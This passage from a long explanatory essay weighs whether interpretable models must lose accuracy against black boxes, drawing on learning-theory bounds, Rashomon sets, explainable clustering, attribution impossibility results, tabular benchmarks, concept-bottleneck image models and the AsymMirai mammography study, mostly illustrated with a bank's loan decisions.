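| Estimation error with 3 past borrowers per town | 1 point | 8 points |
| Total with 3 past borrowers per town | 34% | 39% |
| Total with 101 past borrowers per town | 33% | 31% |

The interpretable model is more accurate when there is little data, but two points less accurate when there is more. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz call a situation a trade-off only if no option satisfies both aims and the choice between them is hard. By that definition, the bank with three borrowers per town faces no trade-off, because the interpretable model satisfies both aims, while the bank with 101 faces one only if two points of accuracy matter to it.

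Dziugaite and colleagues derive the general version from standard learning theory. Estimation error is at most √(C/m), up to a constant factor, where m is the number of training records and C is the capacity of the class, meaning the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. C is 1 for the single decision and 10 for the separate ones. Once m is far larger than the capacity of the larger class, restricting the class can barely reduce estimation error, while any difference in approximation error remains in full.

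One exception favours the larger class. If it contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error can shrink as fast as C/m, where C is the class's capacity and m is the number of records. With 10,000 records and ignoring constants, an interpretable class with a capacity of 10 that can't get close to zero error has an estimation error of up to √(10/10,000), or about 3 percentage points. A class with a capacity of 100 that contains a nearly perfect model has an estimation error of up to 100/10,000, or 1 point. Interpretability is therefore likely to reduce accuracy most where near-perfect prediction is possible.

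Requiring an explainable rule can also increase computing time, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. One example is a rule of the form "refuse if all of these facts hold, or all of these, or all of these", with three lists of yes-or-no facts. Dziugaite and colleagues restate a known result that no efficient program can always learn such a rule and write it in that form, unless a widely held conjecture close to P ≠ NP is false. An efficient program does exist if it may instead return an equivalent rule made of many small "this or this or this" statements that must all hold. With 23 facts there are 97,336 such statements to choose from, so the rule may be unreadable even though it makes the same decisions. This method also needs more data, since the number of records that guarantees success grows with the cube of the number of facts.

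### When many models are nearly as good

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), interpretability reduces accuracy only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. This is less likely when the accurate models are numerous and varied. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that they often are, and he called this the Rashomon effect. He still believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman's observation undermines this belief, because some of the many good models are likely to be simple.

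The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class whose training error L(f) is within a margin θ of the lowest in the class:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

If the best model gets 30% of past cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model that gets at most 31% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, show why a large ratio helps. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the set and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random selection, the chance that at least one of them is in the set is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%.

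Simple models are not a random selection, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Its 1% ratio is also far larger than the ratios they measured. On 38 data sets, using decision trees seven questions deep, even the ratios they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁹. A random selection would then need something like 10³⁹ models to include a good one. The argument must therefore rest on how simple models are distributed among complex ones.

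Their later theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model with nearly the same outputs, and that a small change in outputs causes only a small change in error. If both assumptions hold and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain many non-overlapping balls of models, each ball contains at least one simple model that is also accurate. The conclusion can fail if the simple models are concentrated in one part of the model class.

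The result depends mainly on the assumption that a simple neighbour exists. This is easy to satisfy with one input, since a staircase of ten steps can stay within 5 percentage points of a risk curve that climbs from 0 to 100%. For several inputs, Semenova and colleagues list an approximation result whose error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of flat pieces and d the number of inputs. Halving that error takes twice as many pieces with one input, but more than eight million times as many with 23. A model that depends on all its inputs in an intricate way may therefore have no neighbour simple enough for a person to read.

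Which models count as nearly the best also depends heavily on θ. Semenova and colleagues set it at 5 percentage points in their experiments, so a model could get five more cases in every hundred wrong than the best model and still qualify. In the ten towns, refusing everyone is nearly as good as the best model if θ is 2 points, but not if it is 1.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer an explanation of why large Rashomon sets are common in data about people. Such outcomes are noisy: of two borrowers with identical files, one may lose her job and default. The argument runs as follows:

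1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. For a model that is wrong about 10% of cases, the variance of the error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong about 26% and the variance rises to 0.19.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks her models on held-out data notices the gap and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
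4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one.

For decision trees, they proved the last step under certain assumptions, and they observed it on 19 data sets with trees or linear models. They also found a more direct effect that involves no analyst. Reversing up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets increased the number of nearly optimal trees on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Only the analyst's check on held-out data can show that the best shallow tree matches the best deep one, because the last step compares each class with its own best model.

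Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a model can in principle classify every photograph correctly, and noise gives no reason to expect many good simple models. She adds that complex neural networks haven't made progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong, because in the ten towns the outcomes are very noisy, yet the more complex model predicts more accurately once the bank has 101 borrowers per town.

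### A provable price: grouping customers

For one task, mathematicians have worked out almost exactly how much interpretability can cost. Clustering means sorting records into groups of similar ones when there is no outcome to predict. Suppose a bank wants to divide six customers into two groups, and scores each as above average (1), average (0) or below average (−1) on three measures:

| Customer | Income | Savings | Credit history |
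|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| E | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| F | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A standard method, k-medians, gives each of k groups a centre whose value in each column is the group's median, and adds up the differences between customers and their centres. The natural groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, with centres (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Each customer differs from their centre by 1 in a single column, so these differences add up to 6.

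The interpretable version must define the groups with a threshold tree, which is a decision tree with one leaf per group and one column per question. Two groups require only one question. "Is income above average?" puts B and C in one group, with a cost of 2, and A, D, E and F in the other, with a cost of 8. The total is 10, and by symmetry every other question gives the same result. The best explainable grouping therefore has 1.67 times the cost of the best grouping.

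Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues devised this family of examples in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) and named the ratio the "price of explainability". With d columns, the ratio is at least 2 − 1/d, and they proved that with two groups it never exceeds 2. For k groups, they showed only that the worst case grows at least as fast as the logarithm of k and no faster than k.

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, closed most of that gap. They analysed a method that earlier papers had proposed. It starts from an ordinary grouping and picks single-column cuts at random, among those that separate some of the centres, until every centre is alone. Gupta and colleagues proved that the average cost is at most this many times the original:

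1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

This bound is 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data with k groups for which every threshold tree has an objective value about ln k times the optimum, so no method can do much better in the worst case. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a later proof by an AI research agent that a program can reach the same bound without random choices when the number of groups or columns is fixed.

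The price of explainability depends heavily on how one measures cost. Under k-means, which squares the distances, Gupta and colleagues showed that the worst-case price grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k. The price also depends on what counts as an explainable tree. *SpEx* (2025) cites a result that a tree can reproduce any k-means grouping exactly under a looser definition, though the grouping is then arguably less explainable.

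A bad search for a tree can add far more error than the restriction to trees does. Dasgupta and colleagues describe two dense clusters of 500 points each, with two distant points that belong together, one above each cluster. A standard tree-building program first separates the two clusters, which also separates the distant points. With only three leaves allowed, one of those points must then share a group with a cluster, and the error grows without limit as the points move further away. A tree that first cuts off the two distant points avoids this. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin similarly objects that he was grading the output of his own 1984 program, which did not look for the best tree.

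These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often allow good threshold trees. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree whose clustering cost is within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree's. These results concern how tightly the groups hold together, and a looser grouping of customers doesn't necessarily lead to worse predictions.

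### Limits on explaining a finished model

A bank that keeps its black-box model and explains it afterwards loses no accuracy. The theorems about explanations of this kind concern how much they can reveal.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the same share as it would if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

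Suppose that two models use only an applicant's debts, and that the comparison case owes $10,000:

| Debts | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30% | 30% |
| $35,000 | 55% | 70% |
| $39,000 | 59% | 62% |
| $40,000 | 60% | 60% |

For an applicant who owes $40,000, completeness requires the explanation to assign 30 points to her debts under both models. But paying off $1,000 would lower her risk by 1 point under model A and raise it by 2 points under model B. She can't tell from the 30 points which model is being used.

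Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Someone who sees only the shares can't be sure of doing better than a random guess at whether the output rises or falls with an input. A coin that answers "rises" 70% of the time is right for 70% of rising models and 30% of falling ones, and no way of reading the shares has a better guarantee. The same limit applies to judging whether an input matters at all near the applicant's position. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' results. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this inference is not valid in general.

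The theorems require that inputs can vary continuously around the applicant, that some comparison cases lie outside the range of changes she is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to bend in many places. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition and linear formulas don't. The guarantee covers every model in the class, including odd ones. A lender that forces its model never to lower the risk when debts rise has ruled out model B, so debts can no longer have a positive share where the curve is falling, though they still can where it is flat. If the risk climbed from 30% to 60% between $10,000 and $20,000 and then levelled off, the share would again be 30 points, but paying off $5,000 would not lower the risk.

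As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on altered cases. Two runs, at $40,000 and $39,000, are enough to tell A from B. For a small change, the slope at $40,000 would also be enough.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution fails even for extremely simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated inputs. The paper argues that it is hardly surprising, by contrast, for a short list of shares to fail on a very complicated model. It also shows that scores for whole groups of inputs can succeed where scores for single inputs fail.

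Correlated inputs cause another problem when the bank retrains its model. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and two equally accurate models exist, one relying more on income and the other more on savings. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and savings first for the other, so it can't stay the same across equally good models unless it leaves the two unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this in four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. The Rashomon effect, which gives hope of finding a simple model, thus makes explanations of a complex one less stable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set".

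That leaves Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation of a whole model would make the model unnecessary. It doesn't follow that no such explanation can exist. The three-list rule and its unreadable equivalent make the same decision in every case, so either could serve as a complete account of the other's outputs. If the bank had a readable rule like that, it could use the rule in place of the black box and lose nothing. For a readable stand-in that falls short of perfection, there is a simple bound:

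error of the stand-in ≤ error of the black box + share of cases on which they disagree

A stand-in that agrees with the black box on 98% of applicants is therefore at most 2 points less accurate, and the bank might consider using it directly. Conversely, if every readable model is at least 5 points less accurate than the black box, every readable stand-in must disagree with it on at least 5% of applicants. The bank then can't avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the black box and explaining its decisions with a stand-in, because some applicants would receive an explanation of a decision the black box didn't make.

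The homeowner's bank can't learn from a theorem whether the gap is 5 points or zero. Approximation error depends on the true default rate of every kind of applicant, which the bank doesn't know, and the general bounds are too loose to make up for that. With 10,000 applications and a capacity of 100, √(C/m) is 10 percentage points, five times the difference between the two classes in the ten towns. To measure the gap, the bank has to train both kinds of model and test them on applicants left out of the training data.

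## Accuracy comparisons on tables of records

Comparing the accuracy of a black box and a readable model on held-out applications is easy to get wrong. Every method has settings chosen before training, such as the number of trees in an ensemble or the penalty per rule in a rule list. If a researcher tries 200 settings for the black box and only one for the rule list, the difference in accuracy will mostly reflect how much she tuned each model.

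### Running a fair comparison

The researcher also can't use the test cases to choose the settings. Suppose she has 200 versions of a model, each of which would get 73% of cases right in the long run. On 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves a version's score by about 1.4 percentage points. If these chance errors were independent, the highest of the 200 scores would typically be almost 4 points too high, which is more than many of the gaps researchers argue about.

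Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, describe an unusually strict procedure. For each dataset and method:

1. They cut the records into thirds, train on two of them and test on the other, so that each third serves once as the test. They repeat this with new cuts, ten times for datasets under 2,500 records and three times for larger ones.
2. Within the training records, they try the method's default settings and 200 random alternatives. They score each by training on seven eighths of those records and predicting the remaining eighth, in rotation.
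3. They test the settings with the best inner score on the third they held out.

A few methods skip the second step because they have no tunable settings. The whole comparison involved training about 25 million models and would have taken 15 years if the computers had run one job at a time.

Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and found 51 suitable. They excluded duplicates, tiny tables, tables made from images, data generated by a formula, and data in which the inputs revealed the answer. Datasets with the same name often had different columns, or even different outcomes to predict, in different collections, so scores from two collections were often not comparable. Only 9 of the 72 datasets in the popular CC-18 collection and 39 of the 300 in TALENT met their criteria, though researchers still use both collections.

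Their procedure is designed to find each method's best possible score, which usually comes from averaging many tuned versions of a model. This puts short models at a disadvantage, because averaging twenty rule lists produces a model that is hard to read.

### Additive models against black boxes

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. If predictive power means the improvement over having no model, the remaining gap can still be noticeable. For example, if a complex model cuts the error from 20% to 10%, a simple one with 90% of its power would cut it to 11%.

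In medicine, the traditional readable model is logistic regression, which adds up one straight-line effect per input on the log-odds scale. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, list reviews that compared regression with neural networks or other machine learning, from one on medical research in 2001 to three on heart disease in 2021 and 2022. They object that such comparisons are unfair to readable models, because a readable model such as a generalized additive model can follow a risk that rises, levels off and rises again, which a straight line can't.

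Doohan and colleagues searched for published studies that had tested both additive models and neural networks on the same real data, and found 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better on the three most common measures, AUC and two measures of error for numerical predictions. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, as expected from learning theory, but their advantage shrank over the years. Where a paper reported several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues used the best one, so the scores probably overstate the performance of both kinds of model. Many papers also left out basic facts about the data or the size of the network.

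Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models and seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They ran the experiments themselves, so they didn't have to rely on earlier researchers' tuning, as a review does. The experiments included an extensive search for good settings and took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tables, though black boxes could still be more accurate on some datasets, or slightly more accurate on average. A smaller study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five additive models with six common ones on 12 datasets and also found the additive models competitive.

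Researchers often test the methods they develop, and they may treat them more favorably than rival methods. Mathias Kraus, a co-author of the study by Kruschel and colleagues, led the team that developed IGANN, one of the additive models in that study. In an earlier test, Kraus's team found that IGANN could beat the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), but they had set the number of pair terms the EBM could use to zero. Billa and colleagues, who developed neither model, found that the EBM was often stronger, and they attribute the difference from the earlier result to that setting.

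The bias can also run the other way. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* describes additive models as often having less predictive power than complex ones, and *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes lenders as facing a trade-off. Both papers present new methods for combining accuracy and interpretability, which creates an incentive to present the existing gap as a problem.

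A more basic objection is that being additive may not make a model interpretable. The homeowner's bank, with 23 inputs, would have 23 curves to read and perhaps some surfaces for pairs of inputs. One TALENT dataset has 970 columns. With a model of 100 curves, the bank can still give an applicant an exact account of her own decision by printing her five largest contributions and the sum of the rest. But nobody will read all 100 curves and notice that one looks wrong, and catching such errors is a large part of why the bank would want a readable model.

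### Models small enough to read whole

The accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes is easier to find when "readable" is defined more strictly. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022), in *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility*, counted a model as readable only if it had at most seven parts (rules, coefficients or tree nodes). They tested three kinds of readable model on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Their black boxes were random forests (ensembles of independently grown trees), neural networks, support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between classes), and versions of the readable models with more than 50 parts.

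The main measure was F1, which combines the share of actual defaulters a model catches with the share of flagged people who really default. The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on a few others the readable model was far ahead.

Popular accounts of this study give almost the same percentage as the paper, but for what sounds like the opposite result. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* says a more explainable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets, and INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the claim. This is consistent with the paper only if small losses in accuracy count as no loss, and neither account gives a cutoff. The paper's own figure is the better one to use, and it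 shows that black boxes were usually more accurate, mostly by a small margin.

Even that figure may slightly overstate how often black boxes win. Goethals and colleagues picked the best model on each side by its score on the test cases, so luck raised both sides' scores. It probably raised the black boxes' scores more, because they had up to six candidates on each dataset and the readable models had three. On the other hand, the study left out some of the strongest black boxes for tables, boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

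The gap was larger where a straight line could not separate the two outcomes well. It was smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, which fits the argument by Semenova and colleagues that noise favours simple models. Goethals and colleagues also trained short, readable models to copy the predictions of the best black box instead of the real outcomes. These copies were slightly more accurate on average than short models trained in the usual way, and the improvement came from the datasets on which the black box had been ahead. This may be because the black box filters out some of the noise in the original records.

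Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with each other, so their study can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing one over a black box. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, trying up to 50 settings for each method and limiting trees to a depth of six questions. For numerical outcomes, the EBM ranked first, but its lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, was not statistically significant. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

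They then tried to predict which method would do best from a dataset's size, balance and other features. This worked for numerical outcomes but not for yes-or-no ones such as loan default, so a bank that wants a readable default model has to try several methods. Their results are also relevant to Rudin's complaint about old tree-building programs. On these datasets, a newer program that searches for the best tree produced trees that were much smaller but slightly less accurate than those from ordinary programs.

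### Foundation models and their readable versions

Since about 2022, researchers have been building tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained, mostly on artificial tables, to predict from any table of past cases. Erickson and colleagues found that these models were the most accurate on small datasets, even without tuning, so readable models now have a higher accuracy to match.

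Miftachov and colleagues rebuilt TabICL so that it predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets from TALENT, their version, KernelICL, got 82.88% of cases right, against 83.05% for a single copy of TabICL. By default, TabICL averages the predictions of 32 slightly different runs, which raises its score to 83.33%. The readable version is therefore about 0.2 percentage points less accurate than a single copy of TabICL and about 0.5 points less accurate than the default.

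The 82.88% version is also not very readable. It spreads its weights over so many past cases that, on average, about 29% of the training records effectively count towards a prediction. With 10,000 past loans, a loan officer would have to look at about 2,900 borrowers to check one decision. When the researchers made the explanation short enough to use, by including only the five most similar cases, accuracy fell to 81.28%, which is 2 points below the default TabICL.

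Eisenberg and colleagues (October 2026) ran the broadest test of this kind, with 386 evaluations from four collections. Their own local linear method is built on a newer foundation model, TabICLv2. The table gives the average share of cases each model got right:

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (black box) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
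| Local linear method | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| KernelICL, one version | 82.6% | 87.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees (black box) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM is within 2 points of boosted trees on every collection and marginally ahead on one. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Because the best black box has improved, any conclusion drawn from boosted trees that the gap was nearly closed needs to be reconsidered. Logistic regression is 4 to 9 points behind boosted trees, so the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model also depends heavily on which one the bank chooses.

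The local linear method scores only 0.3 to 1.6 points below TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations. But it depends on the black box to choose the similar cases and to supply the predictions that its formulas imitate. On ten of the datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues tried the method without the case-by-case correction, which left one linear formula for every case. Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 76.1%, so almost 14 points came from the correction, and nobody can interpret how its similar cases are chosen.

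Developers again tested their own method, and they ran the competitors with fixed settings. KernelICL trails the best black box by up to 4.6 points here, much more than in its own developers' test, although the black box is newer and the datasets are different. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited every training set to 1,600 records, which suits foundation models, so the results may not apply to a bank with 100,000 past loans. In *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the blogger mindfulmodeler reports a rule of thumb from a separate benchmark, which is to use boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes with more than about 44,000 records. That benchmark left out logistic regression, the simplest readable model, so it can't show how much accuracy a bank of this size would lose by using it.

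### A loan contest and a re-arrest score

The contest on FICO's home-loan data comes closest to testing the homeowner's case. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes a readable entry with ten named subscores that got 73.8% of applicants right, compared with 73% for the best black box in the comparison. The readable model's developers ran the comparison, and a lead of 0.8 points is too small to show that readable models are better for such data. But the result makes it hard to argue that lenders need a black box for it.

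Many of the contest's 23 inputs, though, are summaries computed from raw credit histories. Experts decided over many years which summaries were useful, and a simple model can benefit from their choices. A neural network that read every monthly payment might find patterns the summaries miss, but the contest could not test that. This objection applies to most results on tables and limits them to cases where good summaries exist. Lenders usually have such summaries, so the result is still relevant to them.

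The other well-known case concerns COMPAS, the secret court score. CORELS, the rule-list program, produced this list from records of defendants in Florida:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.

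It predicts no re-arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that it was about as accurate as COMPAS on these data. INSEAD Knowledge likewise describes COMPAS as no more accurate than a model that uses only age and criminal history.

The comparison favours the rule list in one respect, because the researchers trained CORELS on records from the same population they tested it on, while COMPAS was already finished. A better black box than COMPAS could also be built, so matching its accuracy shows little about how much accuracy a model must generally lose to be readable. The result does undercut the narrower argument that courts must accept a secret score because nothing simpler predicts as well.

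### Half a point over 100,000 loans

Suppose a black box decides 83.3% of loan applications correctly and a readable model 82.8%, which is about the gap in accuracy between the default TabICL and KernelICL. Over 100,000 decisions, the black box would make 16,700 mistakes and the readable model 17,200, or 500 more.

The cost of these mistakes depends on their kind. If the bank loses $10,000 on a borrower who defaults and misses out on $1,000 of profit when it refuses one who would have repaid, the 500 mistakes cost $5 million if they are all defaults and $500,000 if they are all wrong refusals. The share of correct predictions counts both kinds equally, and AUC doesn't include the cost of either.

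The choice of model also affects far more than 500 people. If the two models disagree about 5% of applicants, the bank's choice changes the answer for 5,000 people. The black box is correct for 2,750 of them and the readable model for the other 2,250. The homeowner can therefore infer almost nothing from a half-point difference in average accuracy about which model would judge her correctly.

A gap this small is also hard to detect. On 1,000 test cases, half a point is five applicants. If the models disagree on 5% of cases, chance alone typically shifts the difference between them by about seven applicants. The bank would need around 8,000 test cases before half a point was twice the size of a typical chance shift. Many benchmark datasets are smaller than that in total, so researchers average results over many datasets. But an average gap of 0.45 points over 55 datasets could mean that the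 black box is slightly ahead on all of them, or 25 points ahead on one and level on the other 54. Goethals and colleagues found a pattern closer to the second, so the bank can't assume that its own gap is near the average.

### What benchmarks cannot show

Even a large test on the bank's own records covers only people who received loans, because the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the old loan officers refused nearly everyone with heavy debts, the test includes few such people, and those few had something else in their favour. Both models could score well on past borrowers and be badly wrong about the applicants the bank used to turn away.

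The records are also old by the time anyone uses the model. Benchmarks usually split the data at random, so the test cases come from the same years as the training cases, and Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets where time matters. Billa and colleagues ran a harder test. They made the share of positive cases differ by up to a factor of two between training and testing, and for numerical outcomes they held out a quarter of the range. The EBM and symbolic regression stayed near the top for numerical outcomes. This offers some reassurance about a change in the default rate, but a recession can also change which borrowers default.

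Benchmarks also hold the data fixed, which is Rudin's main complaint about them. If a readable model lets the bank's staff notice that one branch has been entering monthly income as yearly income, correcting the error may add more than half a point of accuracy. Benchmarks don't measure this gain because both models receive the same uncorrected table.

Finally, benchmarks measure the accuracy of a model without human review. At many banks, a loan officer sees the model's score and can overrule it. An interpretable model might help the officer catch mistakes or lead the officer to overrule sound loan refusals.

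## Accuracy comparisons on images and language

Each column of a credit file has a meaning of its own. A colour photograph of the homeowner's house, 224 pixels on each side, is a list of 150,528 brightness values. Nearly all of them change if the camera moves slightly, even though the house is the same, so rules and curves for single pixels are useless. A word carries more meaning than a pixel, but that meaning depends on the words around it. For example, "late" counts against the homeowner in "late payment" but not in "my late husband".

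A model for images or text has to learn its own features first, such as a sagging roof or the meaning of a phrase. Neural networks do this well, but people usually can't follow how they do it. Someone who wants a readable model can leave that part opaque and make only the later steps readable, or try to make the whole network readable. These options affect accuracy very differently, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how much of the model people can read.

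### Prototypes and concepts in images

Early results for readable image models were encouraging. In 2019, Chen, Li and colleagues tested their prototype network, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, on 200 bird species. Adding the prototype layer to standard image networks lowered their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it for some.

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 and tested them on the same bird photographs. These models first predict concepts, such as wing colour, from a photograph, then use those concepts to predict the species. Training the two steps separately gave about 76% accuracy, and training them together gave about 80%, compared with 82% to 83% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the concept models made slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network.

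A concept layer loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete. Suppose the bank's list covers only the roof and the walls, and 20% of the houses with a sound roof and walls are in poor condition because the ground is sinking. The second step receives the same input for every house with a sound roof and walls, so it can't classify more than 80% of them correctly, however good the photographs are. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists this loss of information as a common cause of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

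The layer can also carry information that its labels don't cover. A concept estimate is usually a number between 0 and 1, so its exact value can encode something besides the concept. The first step might give a damaged roof 0.80 if the ground is sinking and 0.90 if it isn't, and the second step can learn to use the difference. The model then predicts more accurately than it could from the labeled concepts alone, but the explanation "roof damaged" misstates the reason for the prediction. If a surveyor corrects the roof estimate to zero, she also unknowingly deletes the information about the ground.

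Training both steps together encourages hidden information in the concept values, because the first step is adjusted to produce whatever improves the second step's predictions. Some of the four points that Koh and colleagues gained from joint training may therefore have come from hidden information. Rounding every concept to yes or no would remove most of it, but would also discard legitimate information about how bad the roof is.

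Later designs often put the extra information in a separate channel. The survey describes models that have an unlabelled pathway alongside the concepts and are trained to limit how much that pathway repeats what the concepts already cover. This recovers accuracy, and people can see how much of a prediction came through the unlabelled pathway, but they can't interpret what it contains.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, dropped the fixed list of concepts. A large multimodal model writes a caption for each image, and a second model classifies the image from the caption alone. They describe the design as free of leakage by construction because the classifier receives no numbers from the image. But the captioning model is a black box, and its wording could still leak the class if it used a phrase more often for one class of image than another. Anything the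 caption omits is also lost, as with a missing concept.

### AsymMirai and Mirai

Researchers examined the accuracy lost to interpretability more closely in breast-cancer screening, by rebuilding half of a leading black-box model, Mirai, in readable form. Mirai is a neural network trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, and it estimates the risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. An image network turns each of the four standard X-ray views, two of each breast, into a grid of features. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then combines the grids into five risk estimates.

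Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found evidence almost by accident that Mirai depends on differences between the left and right breast. Some public datasets had images of only one breast, so they supplied the missing side by mirroring the image. Mirai then predicted low risk for everyone. They mirrored complete examinations as well, and Mirai still predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention.

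They built AsymMirai around that one idea. It keeps Mirai's image network and replaces the transformer with a short calculation:

1. Flip the features of one breast and subtract them from those of the other, location by location.
2. Find the window, covering 1/25 of the view, where the difference is largest.
3. Average the largest differences from the two pairs of views to get a risk score.

A radiologist can see the window as a red box on the mammogram. The box shows the location the model used, unlike a heatmap that a separate program adds afterwards.

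Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on patients from Emory University's hospitals in Atlanta:

| Years ahead | Patients | AUC of AsymMirai | AUC of Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

They call this similar performance and point out that the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The overlap is weak evidence of equality because both models scored the same women and so share much of the chance variation. Their own paired test accounts for this, and the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 0.002 for one year and below 0.001 for the other four. The gap is also not trivial, since at five years AsymMirai's advantage over guessing is 0.05 less than Mirai's 0.21, a loss of nearly a quarter.

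The comparison may even favor AsymMirai, since its developers trained it on other patients from the same Emory collection, while Mirai was trained on data from elsewhere. Rudin is one of the paper's two senior authors, so the group had every reason to find no trade-off, yet it measured one, at least for this design.

Mirai's and AsymMirai's scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so differences between the left and right breasts account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. When the models disagree, nobody can say what other information Mirai used. AsymMirai isn't fully interpretable either. The red box shows where the breasts differ, but the features that differ come from Mirai's image network and have no names.

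In return, the hospital gets a way to spot some mistakes. Donnelly and colleagues show three women who did not develop cancer but whom AsymMirai rated at moderate or high risk. In the first case an implant was missing from one of the images, in the second the breast was badly positioned, and in the third there were harmless calcium deposits. The red box lets a radiologist notice such causes. Mirai correctly rated the first woman low, but it placed the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles of risk without showing why.

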